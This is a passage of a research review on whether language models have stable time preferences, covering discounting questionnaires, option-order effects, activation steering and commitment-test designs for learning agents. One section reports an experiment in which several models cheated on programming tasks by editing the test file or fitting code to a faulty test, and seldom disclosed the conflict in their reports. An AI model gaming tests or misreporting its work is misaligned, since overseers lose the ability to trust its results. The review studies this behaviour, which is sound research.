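The 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested, released between May 2024 and November 2025, had far lower implied interest rates, ranging from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5, and newer models tended to be more reliable. The Kirby questionnaire would barely distinguish these models, because its lowest level corresponds to about 6% a year and the next to about 15%. About half of them would wait on every item, and the rest would choose the immediate payment on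 only three.

The table adds two studies that do not estimate a yearly rate for each model.

| Study | Models | Role in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-3.5 | Survey participant | Almost no response to the interest rate |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, answer only | Survey participant | About 170–220% a year |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, reasoning first | Survey participant | About 120–150% a year |
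| Fish and colleagues | 16 models | Choosing for a user | 3.8–11.4% a year |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 12 models | Various identities and instructions | Discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95 over a few weeks |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | None | Wrong slope for 4B, expected slope for 8B |

### Why the estimates differ so much

GPT-4 had a discount rate of 119% in dollars, and the later GPT-4o had one of 6.7%. The two studies also differed in the role they gave the model, the timing of the sooner reward, the range of amounts and the instructions about reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model or establish that language models became more patient between 2023 and 2025.

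Comparisons within *EconEvals* are safer because it used the same procedure for every model. Newer models are more consistent in this test, but not always more patient. Implied discount rates fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5, but rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The wording and language of the question also matter. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, up from 16% for the same options without that request. Without the request, it chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Fish and colleagues, who asked for reasoning in every case, found that adding one of 36 names for the user made no significant difference for six models. However, a name is a very mild change, since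 it gives the model no reason to think the user needs the money sooner.

Some models respond strongly to being told how patient to be. Mazyaki and colleagues told models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the discount factors. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to it. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two reasoning models also gave patient answers when told to be a finance minister and impatient ones when told to imagine living through a disaster. Telling them they were a person in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect.

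Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the small Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely. A switching-row question would produce an average discount factor for all three, even though the first two ignored the instructions and the third was close to random. Researchers using this format should therefore report the spread of the answers as well as the average, and reverse the order of the rows to check whether the chosen row number changes.

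A study can only measure discount rates within the range its options cover. The highest discount factor that Mazyaki and colleagues' list could return was 0.95, as in a choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Compounded over a year, that is an interest rate of about 95%. A model with the 5% rate typical of *EconEvals* would register as the most patient agent the list allows. *EconEvals* searched for an overall rate between 0% and 20%, which is too low a range for impatient models. GPT-4, with a rate of 119%, would have taken the $100 in every one-year question, since the most it could have got by waiting was $120. It would then have scored about 20% with high reliability. A good questionnaire should start with widely spaced amounts and add finer steps around the point where the model switches.

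Position effects are another source of error. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between investments with different returns and risks. The models almost always ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These effects changed the final choice only when the model was close to indifferent. A discounting questionnaire is unusually exposed to them because it is designed to find the point of indifference. Goli and Singh, and Fish and colleagues, shuffled the options, which stops position from favouring SS or LL on average but makes the answers look noisier.

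All 12 models were also averse to risk. This may be because they value $110 at less than 10% more than $100. If so, the usual scoring overstates their discount rates. For example, a model that valued money by its square root and was indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year would have a discount rate of 4.9%, not 10%. Nobody has shown that the models value money this way, but gambles like those described earlier could test it.

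### Do language models discount hyperbolically?

A high discount rate does not imply preference reversals, so researchers have to test the shape of the discount curve separately. Fish and colleagues mention earlier work on "utility engineering" by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who suggested that language models may discount hyperbolically.

The four delays in *EconEvals* provide a check on this idea, though not an exact replication. Under hyperbolic discounting, the implied yearly rate should fall steadily as the delay gets longer. The table shows the results for four models, with two calculated hyperbolas for comparison.

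| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Hyperbola matched to it at 1 month | 24.8% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Hyperbola matched to it at 1 month | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the discount rate falls much faster between one month and six months than hyperbolic discounting predicts. For GPT-5, the hyperbolic and exponential curves are nearly the same even at a five-year delay. For 12 of the 16 models, the rate is higher at five years than at one year, which is the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. These results give little support to hyperbolic discounting as a general description of how language models discount.

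A simpler possible explanation for the high rates at one month, suggested by Fish and colleagues, is that a model allows for the trouble of arranging or collecting a later payment. A fixed cost of $1 on a $100 reward adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate at one month but only about 1 point at one year. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month partly because the extra $5 was not worth the effort of keeping track of the payment.

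Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.99 would look almost the same as a fixed cost of $1, because every sooner reward in *EconEvals* was immediate. Larger sums would help to distinguish the two. With $10,000 instead of $100, the fixed cost would fall from 1% of the reward to 0.01%, while the effect of β would stay at 1%. Goli and Singh's design avoids the problem by placing the sooner reward a month away, but this also hides any effect of β.

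A researcher might test for preference reversal directly by asking a model to choose between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, included one question on hyperbolic discounting among 16 questions from research on human biases. They asked each model the question 100 times and classified its answers as rational, human-like or neither. GPT-4 gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer every time, and Llama 3 70B did so 93% of the time.

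GPT-4 was thus very impatient in one study and free of this bias in another, and the two results are compatible. The human-like answers are harder to interpret. A hundred replies to one question show that a model answers that question consistently, but they don't show that it would reverse its preference for other amounts and dates. The question also comes from an example in a well-known review of time discounting, so a model may have been trained on many descriptions of what people typically choose. New amounts, unusual delays and rewards other than money would make those descriptions less likely to influence the answer.

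Bini and colleagues also found that telling models to think like a rational investor had only a small effect. Across 12 models and six questions about preferences, it raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points. Telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points.

### Three readings of an elicited rate

A discount rate elicited from a language model, even if it is precise and consistent, could describe the model's prediction of human choices, its advice to a user, or a preference that guides its own actions.

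A model prompted to play a survey participant may well be predicting what a participant would say, since it was trained to continue human text. Differences between languages loosely fit this reading. Goli and Singh found slightly lower discount rates in languages that can describe the future without a special tense, such as German and Mandarin, and earlier research had found that speakers of such languages are more patient. But GPT-4's rate in dollars was at least four times as high as in the human studies they cite, so if it was predicting what people would choose, it did so badly.

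The prompt in *EconEvals* asks the model to choose on a user's behalf, so the answer is a form of financial advice. A good adviser would use a positive discount rate even without any impatience. If the user can earn 5% a year at a bank, $100 today will become $105, so it makes no sense to wait a year for $103. Most of the implied rates are in the range that this reasoning might produce. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanation also mentioned emergencies, the risk that the payer would default and the model's lack of information about the user's finances, all of which concern the user's situation.

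Fish and colleagues checked ability by telling 15 of the models to decide according to a particular interest rate between 1% and 20%. The models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, which shows how easily an instruction overrides the default. A more revealing test would mention only the interest rate at the user's bank. If the model's switching point moved with that rate, the original answers were probably advice rather than a fixed preference about time.

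These studies provide the least evidence for the reading that matters most for precommitment, the one about the model's own actions. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of a model that had to choose between $20 and $30. The model noted that it had no personal preferences and could not receive money, considered answering "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. Its choice seems to reflect which answer it thought was expected.

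Mazyaki and colleagues come closest to asking about the model itself. When they told DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini to act as an AI agent or assistant, both gave patient answers, and the researchers concluded that the models saw themselves as future-oriented. But the same models also gave patient answers as finance ministers and impatient ones as disaster victims, so their answers as an AI may have been role-play too.

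To find out whether an elicited rate guides behaviour, a researcher would have to compare it with choices that affect the model's own work. An agent with a limited number of steps to complete a task could choose between a quick partial result and a slower but better one. The researcher could then compare the delay at which the agent is indifferent between the two with its questionnaire answers. Because the units would differ, the comparison would have to be across models or across versions of one model. If the answers measure something that guides action, the models or versions that give more patient answers should also wait longer in the task.

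Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, could provide the necessary versions. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices came very close to the targets. A similar study of delay could train copies of one model to answer money questions as if k were 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per day. If the scoring works, the Kirby questionnaire should recover those values. If the copies then behaved identically in tasks of their own, the training would have changed their answers about money without changing how they act.

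## Checking whether a language model's answers reflect a stable preference

If a language model has a stable time preference, its discount rate should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options, but its choices should change when something relevant does, such as a deadline. Two studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence on whether current models behave this way. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested 30 models on investment choices and examined the internal activity of one.

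### Option order

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked each model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline, so either answer was reasonable. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later payment on these prompts.

| Model | Earlier payment listed first | Later payment listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
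| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, so it looks almost indifferent when its results are averaged over both orders. Shuffling the options would produce the same misleading average, so researchers should report the results for each order separately.

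Position can also distort a Kirby score. Ozer and Nti labelled the immediate reward A in half of their questionnaires and B in the other half. A model that always answers "A" would score 0.25 on the first half and 0.00016 on the second. The geometric mean of these scores is about 0.006, which looks like an ordinary discount rate.

This problem affected one of their results. When the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, k appeared to rise 1.4-fold. After the researchers excluded questionnaires with the same letter for every answer, the rise shrank to 1.1-fold and was no longer statistically significant. However, the exclusion could also have removed consistently patient answers. The immediate reward kept the same letter throughout each questionnaire, so a model that chose to wait on every item would also have given the same letter 27 times. Switching the letters from item to item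 would distinguish position bias from extreme patience.

### Rescaled amounts

A model may have seen the Kirby items during training, so Ozer and Nti multiplied all the dollar amounts by 1.3 in half of the questionnaires. This leaves the k of each item unchanged, so a stable preference should produce about the same score on both versions. The published results combine the two versions and therefore do not show whether the scores agreed. A small multiplier is best because people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and a model could do the same without being inconsistent.

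Changing only the later amount is a harder test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first gave the standard questionnaire to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model. All four had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for Kirby's human controls. For the two Qwen models, they then kept today's amount and the delay fixed and searched for the later amount, up to 20 times today's, at which the answer switched.

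| Model | k from the standard questionnaire | Median k from the search | Items with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |

The same models thus looked more patient than people by one method and less patient by the other. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so it cannot explain the difference. The standard questionnaire did not reveal the inconsistency, since a single k matched 89% of Qwen3-4B's answers.

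Asking Qwen3-4B for reasoning did not make it more consistent. With reasoning, it had a switching point on only ten items, and it preferred $31 today to $620 in seven days. That choice implies a k above 2.7, more than ten times the highest value the questionnaire can return. The prompt had cast the model as a 35-year-old with a stable job, so these figures may not describe the model's own preferences.

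### Fresh and continued conversations

Ozer and Nti tested two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times in each condition. Without pressure, all seven were patient, with median k values between 0.0003 and 0.006.

The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to think it was under pressure. In a fresh conversation, this raised k 2.8-fold on average. The increase came mainly from Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus, and k did not change in the other three models. When the sentence followed a first round of answers in the same conversation, k rose 12.6-fold from that round. The answers shifted toward the immediate reward in 87% of these 209 conversations and away from it in 1.4%.

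For example, a model with k = 0.002 chooses the money today on 9 of the 27 items. It would choose the money today on 12 items if k were 2.8 times as high, and on 18 if k were 12.6 times as high.

Ozer and Nti conclude that most of the effect is a response to a conversational cue. In their interpretation, a model responds to a repeated question as if it were a request for a different answer. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to give the answers a user seems to want. The first-round answers did not differ from those in the baseline condition, so the longer conversation had no effect before the follow-up. The wording of the follow-up may also have contributed. In the pilot study, it asked for "honest responses for the same questions", which could suggest that the first answers had not been honest.

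The experiment did not include a follow-up that repeated the questions without mentioning pressure, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of mentioning pressure. A follow-up that described the model as relaxed would also help. If the model then became more patient, it would be following the suggestion in the prompt, not just changing its answers.

This cue could produce a false preference reversal. Suppose a researcher asks both questions from the earlier $100-or-$110 test in one conversation, with the distant choice first. A model that treats the second question as a request for a different answer may switch to the $100, as a hyperbolic discounter would. Asking the questions in separate conversations avoids this. If a test needs a single conversation, some runs should put the near choice first.

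### Deadlines

A deadline can give an investment question a right answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models for the option with the greatest benefit within a stated time. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so no discount rate could justify choosing the ten-year payment. They combined ten deadline settings, three later amounts, eight descriptions of the situation, two label styles and two option orders into 960 prompts per model.

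Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model that answers without reasoning first, chose the ten-year payment on 47% of prompts with a one-year deadline, 50% with a two-year deadline and 53% with a five-year deadline. It nearly always took the option listed first rather than choosing at random, so swapping the order of the options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The same model had been among the least affected by order when there was no deadline, so a model that passes the order check on one kind of question can still fail it on another.

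Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the Claude models followed a simple rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was under ten years. The experiment cannot distinguish this rule from correct reasoning at those deadlines, because the payments came at six months and ten years, so both would lead to the same choices. The smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on option order at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, which gives the suggestion some support. Moving the later payment to three years would be a clearer test. A model that compares the dates should then start choosing the later payment at a three-year deadline, while one that follows the ten-year rule should still take the earlier payment.

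A model that passes this check can use dates to rule out an option, but it could still have no stable way of weighing money against delay when both payments would arrive in time.

### Agreement with action

A model's answers to a questionnaire have no consequences for it, so they may not predict what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction in economics between stated and revealed preferences to this problem. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in concrete situations.

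Ozer and Nti gave language models written dilemmas about work, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when they answered as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation.

The researchers then gave models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers instructed the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model cheated if it edited the test file or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

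| Model | Shortcuts chosen in written dilemmas | Cheating in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro together | 63 of 400 | 161 of 240 |

The planned analysis covered five models, and the researchers added Gemini and Kimi later. Across the 15 combinations of those five models and three levels of pressure, the rank correlation between stated willingness and cheating was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). With all seven models it was 0.08.

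These correlations are imprecise because four of the seven models never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, which left little variation in the stated answers to compare with cheating. The dilemmas also described different situations from the programming tasks.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. The original gap may therefore partly reflect how the models resolved unclear instructions. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all of it, since the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating cases but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%.

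Two other studies suggest that the gap extends beyond this comparison. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted their choices, even in scenarios based on the same statements. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that the link between self-reported traits and behaviour was near chance for small and medium-sized models and only sporadic for the largest. Kirby items might predict behaviour better, because a model answers them by making a choice rather than describing itself. However, none of these studies compared a model's k with how long it would wait in a task.

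*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) introduces a task that could supply the second half of that comparison. At each simulated minute, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided whether to eat a marshmallow for a reward of 1 or keep waiting. If it waited about 20 minutes, it received 2. Agents waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs, ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%, and waited at first but ate later in about 11.6%.

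Discounting alone can't explain why some agents waited at first and later gave in. The remaining wait gets shorter as time passes. Whatever the discount function, if value falls with delay, an agent that prefers 2 units in 20 minutes to 1 unit now should also prefer 2 units in 10 minutes to 1 unit now. Noise, the influence of other agents or the growing record of the conversation could explain the change.

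Describing the agent as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating in any given minute by 66. Without descriptions of age and craving, nearly all the agents waited. Context therefore still affects patience when it is measured through action, so a comparison with questionnaire answers should use the same role and setting for both.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

A model's written reasoning can conflict with the option it chooses. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to answer as a person in treatment for heroin use, choosing between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the later sum was $924, the model's reasoning favored taking the money today, and it answered "now". At $925 its reasoning was almost the same, but it answered "later". That switching point implies a discount rate k of 0.117, about 290 times the k of the original item, in which the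 later sum was $50.

Researchers can look for the causes of a choice more directly by changing a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position.

Activation patching tests whether a particular part affects a choice:

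1. Run the model on two similar prompts that lead to different choices, and record the activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace the activations of one part with those recorded from the first.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves toward the first choice.

Let y be the logit of the earlier payment minus the logit of the later one. Suppose y is 3 when the prompt gives an eight-month deadline and −2 when it gives none. If patching one part of the first run into the second raises y from −2 to 0, that part has restored 40% of the difference. Patching from the second run into the first measures how much of the original preference the patch removes.

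Rios-Sialer and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, using 71 pairs of prompts. Replacing the attention activations in layer 24 had the largest effect, removing about 56% of the difference on average. The attention part of layer 21 and the MLPs of layers 31 and 35 came next. Based on these results and their other methods, the researchers placed temporal preference in layers 17 to 35.

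That range covers more than half of the network, so the localisation is coarse. The same region also carries unrelated information. A simple classifier using activations from layers 19 to 31 could detect with about 95% accuracy whether earlier steps in a chain of arithmetic contained errors. Of the 71 pairs, 57 had a deadline in both prompts and only ten had no deadline in either. The patching results are therefore better evidence of how the network processes a stated deadline than of its preference when there is none.

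Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. To build the vector, the researchers took 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers, averaged the activations for each type, and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one. They rescaled the difference to length 1 to get v, then replaced the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. A positive α should favour long-term answers and a negative α short-term ones.

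The steering test used 20 new prompts and scored the model by the average log-probability of the words in the long-term answer minus the same average for the short-term answer. The score rose from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 with α = 50 at layer 22. Steering therefore raised the relative odds of the long-term answer about 3.4-fold (e^(1.39 − 0.17) ≈ 3.4). Because these odds are a per-word average, the result does not mean that the model chose the long-term answer 3.4 times as often.

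Steering also changed the advice the model gave in reply to open questions. With a positive α, it wrote more about resilience and redesign, and with a negative α, more about urgent steps. At a strength of 60 in either direction, the text became incoherent. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and had much less effect at layer 26, where a classifier was best at distinguishing short-term from long-term answers, with 99.2% accuracy. High classifier accuracy at a layer therefore does not show that steering at that layer will control the model's choice.

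These results show that researchers can alter the model's choices by changing the vector, but not that the model has a drive toward later rewards. A vector that made the model's writing more formal might also make the long-term answers more probable, because those answers sound more like a strategy document. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that their vector may capture features that merely accompany long-term thinking. To establish a drive, researchers would need evidence that the unsteered network uses the vector's direction to favour later rewards across different tasks, even when other influences oppose it.

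It is also unknown whether the vector changes how the model discounts money, because the researchers measured k only in models they did not steer. They could give the steered model the Kirby questionnaire at several values of α, varying the amounts and option order. If the vector controls time preference, k should fall steadily as α rises, while answers to questions unrelated to time should stay the same.

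### A changing state or no preference?

Ozer and Nti interpret k in language models as a state, meaning a preference that depends on the situation, rather than a lasting trait. The regularity of their results supports this. Models gave similar answers whenever they were given the plain questionnaire at the start of a conversation, and pressure nearly always shifted their answers in the same direction. Situations affect people's patience too. In a 2013 experiment that Ozer and Nti cite, children waited longer for a second treat when they had reason to trust the experimenter, but this does not mean that the children had no preference.

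Others could argue that a model has no preference to measure and only predicts what fits the conversation. When Ozer and Nti first gave Qwen the questionnaire, it waited for the larger sum every time, on the grounds that subjective time preference does not apply to an AI. After the pressure follow-up, it took the immediate reward on 21 of the 27 items. A model that answered Mazyaki and colleagues' price list similarly wrote that it had no personal preferences and had used research on hyperbolic discounting to estimate where a typical person would switch. Such explanations are weak evidence, since a model's reasoning can contradict its answer. But if a model's choices follow whatever the conversation suggests, we can explain them by the conversation without attributing a preference to the model.

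Tak and colleagues make the disagreement testable by distinguishing emotions that change what an agent prefers while leaving its choices consistent with one another from emotions that disrupt that consistency. They induced emotions in language models through prompts and through steering. Both methods modestly reduced consistency, with larger reductions at higher strengths. The models' choices remained orderly enough to analyse, so the result falls between the two possibilities.

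The same test would work for discounting. A researcher could hold the role and the conversation fixed, then estimate k from the original items, from rescaled items and from a search for switching points, presenting the options in both orders. If k is a state, these estimates should agree within each context, even if they differ between contexts. Qwen3-4B fails this test, because its estimated k differed sevenfold between two procedures that used the same role. Ozer and Nti estimated k in only one way, so the question is still open for the seven models they studied.

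## Designing a test of whether an agent pays to restrict its future options

Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents can all have the same k, so even a stable estimate of k would not show whether an agent will give something up to restrict its future options. A direct test offers the agent the choice that the pigeons faced, but makes it give something up to commit. Economists have run many such tests on people, often with weak controls. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) counts 33 studies of whether people take up commitment contracts, only 17 of which mention any reason for accepting one besides wanting to restrict oneself.

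### The protocol for a reinforcement learner

The agent again moves from P either to C, which offers both SS and LL, or to N, which offers only LL. In this version, SS is 10 units immediately, LL is 20 units after 20 steps, and P comes 40 steps before C or N. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per step.

1. Find a temptation. Start the agent at C and adjust SS until the agent takes it in nearly every trial. Here SS is worth 10 at C and LL is worth 20/3, or 6.7.
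2. Check what the agent prefers from a distance. At P, offer a binding choice between a branch with only SS and a branch with only LL. These are worth 10/5 = 2.0 and 20/7 = 2.9, so the agent should choose LL.
3. Offer the removal at a price. At P, the agent can go to C for free or pay to go to N, and the environment deducts the payment at once.
4. Vary the price and the delay between episodes, and include both in what the agent observes.
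5. Let the choice happen. In a random share of the episodes where the agent pays, refund the price, send the agent to C anyway and record what it takes.

Step 2 does not require the agent to predict its own behaviour, so naive, sophisticated and resolute agents should all choose LL. An agent that chooses SS there is simply impatient and has nothing to gain from N. The researcher sees what the buyers do when tempted only in step 5. The refund matters if the agent learns from these episodes, because an agent that paid every time but had half of its purchases fail would offer only half as much.

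A learner also needs to experience every branch before the measurement. Experimenters can check the whole procedure by running it on two copies of the network with many value heads, one trained with the whole-agent rule and one without. Only the first should buy the restriction.

### How much each kind of agent should pay

The sophisticated agent knows that it will take SS at C, so it values C at 2.0 and N at 2.86. It will pay up to 0.86 units immediately. If the environment instead subtracts the price from LL on delivery, the limit is 6 units, because (20 − 6)/7 = 2.0. A reported price is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports when the agent paid it.

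The naive and resolute agents both expect to take LL at C, so they pay nothing. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 takes LL in any case. One with γ = 0.95 prefers SS at both points and would need to receive 0.36 units to enter N.

Mistakes complicate this picture. Suppose that an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 slips and takes SS in one trial out of five, and that its values reflect this. At P, LL is worth 10.94 to it and SS is worth 6.69, so avoiding the slips is worth 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85 units. That is almost exactly what the sophisticated hyperbolic agent would pay, although this agent's preferences never reverse. Varying the delay separates the two:

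| Steps between the offer and the choice | Highest price, sophisticated hyperbolic agent | Highest price, exponential agent that slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The agent that slips pays most for a last-minute offer. The hyperbolic agent pays most at about 38 steps and nothing in the last ten, when it already prefers SS. Establishing this pattern requires testing more than one delay. At C, the hyperbolic agent takes SS every time, while the agent that slips takes it in 20% of trials. The test can also let the agent undo its choice at C for free. An agent that slipped should usually switch to LL, and an agent that prefers SS should keep it.

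### Control arms

An agent might pay for reasons unrelated to temptation. It might prefer shorter menus, accept most offers, or not understand the price. Six further conditions help to identify these cases.

| Condition | What the agent is offered at P | Expected result if the agent buys only to avoid SS |
|---|---|---|
| Remove LL | Pay to face only SS | No purchases |
| Remove an unused option | Pay to remove a reward of 1 that the agent never takes | No purchases |
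| Free removal | Remove SS at a price of zero | Purchases, at least as many as at any positive price |
| Imposed removal | Nothing; the environment removes SS at random | No purchase to make |
| Keep options open | SS will disappear unless the agent pays | No purchases |
| Weak penalty | Pay for a small fine on SS | No purchases if the fine is too small to work |

The first two conditions measure pointless purchases. The sophisticated agent gains nothing from losing LL, since it will take SS at C anyway, and the naive agent would expect to be worse off. Free removal tests whether the agent can recognise and use the option, but choosing it is weak evidence of demand, because naive and resolute agents are indifferent at a price of zero and may pick either branch. Imposed removal measures how the restriction affects the agent's reward and performance, without relying on a comparison between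 buyers and non-buyers, who may differ in other ways.

In the offer to keep SS available, SS is removed by default unless the agent pays to keep it. An agent that pays both to remove SS and to keep it is probably responding to the offer itself. In the worked example, only the impatient exponential agent should pay to keep SS, and it should pay at most 0.36 units.

The last condition tests whether the agent can recognize a commitment that is too weak. A fine of 4 reduces SS to 6 at C, below LL's 6.7, so it works as well as removal and the sophisticated agent would again pay up to 0.86. A fine of 3 leaves SS at 7, so the agent would still take SS and lose the fine. It should therefore refuse this fine even when the offer is free. An agent that buys both fines equally often has not understood their effects.

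An experiment with people shows why such conditions matter. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and a contract that paid $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in four weeks. A consistent person has no reason to choose the contract, yet 64% chose it for eight visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only for visiting fewer times than the threshold, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Nearly half of the people who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less at the same threshold.

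Someone might reasonably want one of these contracts, but no self-control problem explains wanting both. Misreading the contracts doesn't explain this well either, because people who expected to visit often were more likely to take the first kind and less likely to take the second, so they could tell the two apart. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudged the contracts' value or felt some pressure to accept. Without the second contract, the 49% take-up of the first would have looked like widespread demand for commitment.

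### What experiments on people add to the design

Laboratory experiments let researchers control the temptation and observe what happens to people who tried to avoid it. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave 120 people a dull task in which they watched a changing number and earned $2 for each of five correct answers. The temptation was to read a strange personal story by someone else in the room, which meant giving up the payment for one answer. Participants ranked three menus: no story, the story for certain, and a choice during the task. They also stated how many cents they would pay, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a menu they had ranked higher.

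Half of the time, participants received the menu with the choice regardless of what they had ranked first, so Toussaert could observe people who had asked for commitment but not received it. About 36% of participants ranked "no story" first, the choice second and the story last. The share fell to 23% after accounting for the prices they would pay. Only one of the 27 people with this ranking who faced the choice read the story. These people apparently wanted to avoid the effort of resisting, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation. Under a simple reversal, having the choice would be no better than getting the story for certain, but only 2.5% of participants ranked the options that way.

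Recognising an artificial agent of this kind requires the baseline at C. Toussaert's data also suggest that resisting might reduce accuracy. Among people without access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice, though the difference was only marginally significant after adjusting for preferences. Imposed removal allows a cleaner comparison because the environment can remove the option independently of the agent's preferences.

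Toussaert also asked participants to predict their behaviour. Paying people for accurate predictions about themselves gives them a reason to make the predictions come true, so she instead paid them for correctly predicting the choice of someone else with the same ranking. With an artificial agent, the researcher can improve on this method by asking it, at P, what a separate copy will take at C, and rewarding a correct answer. A reinforcement learner can answer by placing a small bet.

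The agent's prediction of its own later choice helps to interpret the purchase. An agent that predicts SS and pays to remove it behaves as a sophisticated agent would. An agent that predicts LL, pays nothing and then takes SS looks naive. An agent that correctly predicts LL and still pays may lose utility by resisting SS, or it may just tend to buy things, and the control arms can help to tell which.

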